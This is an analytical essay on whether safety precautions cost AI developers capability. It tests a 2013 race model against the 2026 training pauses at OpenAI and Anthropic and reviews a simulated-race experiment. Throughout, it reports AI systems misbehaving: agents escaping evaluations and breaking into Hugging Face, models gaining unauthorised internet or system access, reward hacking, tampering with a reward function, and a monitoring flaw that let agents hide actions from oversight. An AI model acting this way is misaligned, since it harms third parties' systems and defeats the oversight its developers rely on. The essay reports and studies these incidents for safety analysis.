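In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training to make it safer. Their accounts of these pauses are useful evidence on whether precautions slow a developer down, although both companies have an interest in looking careful. The accounts are much weaker evidence on whether safety subtracts from capability, because most of the evidence would look the same if safety reduced capability proportionally or along a curve.

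### What the 2026 pauses cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early signs that Astra, its next model, might be capable of serious cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and it writes that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

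OpenAI paused model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

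Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists a longer series of delays. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments (the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning) for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. Over the summer, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* judges that this pause was probably expensive, but smaller than OpenAI's.

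The longest delay is more recent. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building the model. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he said the delay would last six weeks or more and that no safety incident had caused it. Smaller research projects are continuing, and he expects them to make up part of the lost time.

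These accounts support the claim that many precautions slow development. It is harder to show that the delays made any developer fall behind, because a developer can lose ground after a pause for unrelated reasons. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue was nearly 20% below its internal forecast by the end of November, but the people who told the Wall Street Journal about the shortfall largely blamed the lacklustre debut of a later model, GPT-6.2.

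The accounts don't establish whether safety takes a fixed amount or a share of a developer's resources, since they contain examples of both. A two-week pause takes two weeks from any developer that adopts it. But OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, so a developer that runs its models twice as much needs twice as much computing power to monitor them.

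The incidents that Anthropic reported in July count against the claim that the amount of capability a team gives up equals its chance of avoiding a disaster. Somebody had mistakenly left internet access open in another organisation's test environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to check the configuration before every evaluation, which might have prevented the incidents. This check must delay work far less than a month-long freeze, and nobody knows what the freeze prevented.

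### Two weeks on a capabilities index

One can roughly measure how much a pause matters in points on the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI models. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, two weeks of progress is about 0.5 points. The best models of the top two developers were about 2 points apart in early September, so losing two weeks of progress would have cut the leader's lead by a quarter. Anthropic's six-week delay would equal 1.6 points, most of the gap.

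These are probably overestimates, because neither developer stopped all of its research. Computing power also keeps growing during a pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models this effect over an 18-month "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. By the paper's formulas, a lab that stops capability research for two weeks at the start of the takeoff finishes only about five days late, because it does the missed work later with more powerful computers. If it stops for two weeks just before the end, it finishes the full two weeks late.

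The index isn't enough to estimate μ, the range of capabilities divided by the capability a team gives up for full safety, because nobody knows how much safety the two-week pause added. Suppose the range is 6 index points, since the average gap between two teams in the model is a third of the range. If the pause made a disaster 10 percentage points less likely, full safety would mean giving up 5 index points, and μ would be 1.2. If it made a disaster only 1 percentage point less likely, full safety would mean giving up 50 index points, and μ would be 0.12. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and public information, the 2013 formulas give a disaster risk of 36% in the first case and 92% in the second.

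Even the 6-point range is doubtful, because the index measures what developers achieved after taking their precautions. That makes it closer to the score, c − s, than to capability. In the model's equilibrium under public information, the two scores are equal unless the leader is fully safe, so the gap in capability could be large even when the gap on the index is small. The index also rates models on existing tests, and the developer that does best on them isn't necessarily the closest to building the AI that the 2013 paper is about.

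### When precautions improve the product

A LessWrong commenter objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to be effective. The commenter gave the example of a computer system that can bring new programs into itself, where useless and malicious programs both thrive if the designers are careless.

Anthropic's repairs to its training environments fit this argument. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it was using to train its models. The problems ranged from broken tasks to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without completing the task. Models learn little of use from broken tasks and learn to cheat from tasks that reward cheating, so fixing these environments should make models both safer and more useful.

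Anthropic also tested what happens without such repairs. It trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to reward hacking, then gave it simulated cybersecurity tasks. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other systems, and it would tamper with its own reward function. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment is good evidence that poor training environments are dangerous, but it is less informative about how much performance Anthropic gains by fixing them. The freeze that made the repairs possible still took a month.

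OpenAI describes Astra as much more capable at cybersecurity than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and as its "most aligned model to date". The company gave both models very hard security tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra might have been more capable still, or ready sooner, without its safety training, and a comparison between two generations can't show whether it would have been. A fairer comparison would be between two versions of Astra that differed only in their precautions.

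Some of Astra's safety measures do make it less useful to users. OpenAI warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and that it expects more of these disruptions at launch than it ultimately wants.

The objection therefore seems right about only some precautions. If teams take the useful ones first, the 2013 results change mainly for the most dangerous races. For example, if a team can reach a safety level of 0.3 without losing capability, and safety above that level reduces capability as usual, no team has a reason to go below 0.3. With two teams, no information, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.1, the disaster risk then falls from 90% to 70%. When μ is 0.5, the teams choose a safety level of 0.5 anyway, so these precautions make no difference.

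### Whether the leader pays more

In the 2013 model, a unit of safety lowers a team's performance by the same amount however capable the team is. OpenAI's rules suggest that the burden of safety grows with capability. OpenAI requires its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For Astra, it requires the monitoring for all tool use, and it reserves its strictest security for Astra and for cybersecurity work. Anthropic likewise writes that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

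But a leader also has advantages. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon. Before it resumed training in October, it had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. If better models find more flaws, the developer with the best model can protect itself with less effort. A trailing developer, though, can learn from the leader's mistakes. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered its own July incidents because OpenAI had disclosed what happened at Hugging Face.

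The difference could change the disaster risk a great deal. In the earlier race between capabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, with an enmity of 0.5 and public information, the leader's safety level is 0.4. If each unit of safety instead lowered the leader's score by 1.5 units and the runner-up's by only 1, the runner-up could win only with a safety level below 1.5s − 0.2, where s is the leader's safety level. The runner-up would stop competing when that limit equals 0.5s, so the leader's safety level would be 0.2 and the disaster risk would rise from 60% to 80%. If each unit of safety lowered the leader's score by only 0.8, its safety level would be 0.67 and the risk would fall to 33%.

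To judge which case is closer to the truth, we would need to compare the burden of the same precaution on developers with different capabilities. OpenAI's 20% figure would be more useful if a weaker developer published its own figure for the same monitoring, or if OpenAI gave separate figures for Sol and Astra. The independent experts whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies, with the same access as employees, could in principle collect such figures.

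OpenAI and Anthropic also describe safety as something that has to keep up with capability, which conflicts with a more basic feature of the model. In the model, a team's chance of avoiding a disaster is s, however capable its AI is, so the same reduction in capability always gives the same protection. But OpenAI tightened its rules because it believed that precautions suited to Sol were not enough for Astra. In a September statement, it adds that it can't assume progress in safety will keep pace, and Anthropic wants alignment and security to mature faster than capabilities advance.

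*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, is closer to this description, because the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a rising safety threshold. A firm far behind can therefore race without adding to the danger, whereas in the 2013 model the weaker team takes greater risks. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, but advancing no faster than safety can be. At intermediate levels, both can be equilibria. In one intermediate example, safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of what it would have earned by racing. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, the leader would gain by slowing down. What a firm gives up by taking a precaution thus depends on how its rival responds,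 unlike in the 2013 model.

### What people do in a simulated race

The model predicts that weaker teams choose less safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked for similar behaviour in a game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment and 338 were included in the main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize.

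A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the difference was negligible (a Cohen's d of 0.03, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small). They also expected people's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing the first results. People there chose Unsafe more often than in the other two groups,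 with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. (One figure caption gives this difference the wrong way round, but the regressions and the discussion agree on its direction.)

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step of lead was instead associated with about 19% higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, partly because choosing Unsafe is how a player gets ahead. This makes it hard to separate the effect of being behind from the habits that put a player behind.

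The clearest result is that participants who had played Safe had about 80% higher odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round if their rival had played Unsafe than if the rival had also played Safe. This apparent imitation resembles the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe, in which each team cuts its safety in response to the others. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the association may not be an effect of the rival's choice.

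The experiment can't test whether safety subtracts from capability, because its rules assume that it does. Choosing Safe reduces a player's progress by half a step in every round, whoever the player is and however far ahead they are. These reductions add up, so over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, a player who always chooses Safe ends up 4.5 steps behind one who never does. In the 2013 model, a team chooses one safety level, which is subtracted only once. The experiment's participants also all started level, and a loser kept its earnings whether or not the winner had a setback. A better test of the 2013 prediction would give some players a random head start and make a setback hurt both players.

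### Careful developers in a close race

Emery-Xu and colleagues object that leading AI developers invest more in safety than the 2013 model predicts for close rivals. The pauses of 2026 strengthen this objection, because OpenAI and Anthropic were close rivals and both gave up training time.

Other parts of the 2026 record look more like the race Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. Developers were investing in safety but had still left serious gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company already had tools that could have detected what its agents were about to do before the Hugging Face attack. According to 杨's Chinese news report, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, it had not used them in that evaluation because it had underestimated the system. Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence where it needed several. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems,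 the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic's policy also moved towards the 2013 prediction. It had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This rule is close to the model's equilibrium, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows.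 When Anthropic postponed its next flagship model in November, it had already pulled ahead of OpenAI in the market for coding and productivity tools, so the delay also fits the prediction.

OpenAI's two training pauses fit the model less well. In the model, the weaker team takes fewer precautions, and OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic commercially. But OpenAI had the highest score on Epoch's index in September, so whether it counts as the leader depends on the measure.

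The pauses also support the objection, made on LessWrong, that a laboratory may increase its precautions during the race once it learns that its systems are more dangerous than it had thought. This counts against the model's assumption that each laboratory chooses its safety level only once, but not against subtracting safety from capability.

How rivals respond to a pause would be a better test of whether developers race as the 2013 model describes. In that model, a rival should cut its own safety and overtake a leader that becomes safer than its lead allows. Anthropic instead paused some of its training the same summer OpenAI did. But Anthropic had just discovered incidents of its own, so its pause is weak evidence of what a rival without such problems would have done.
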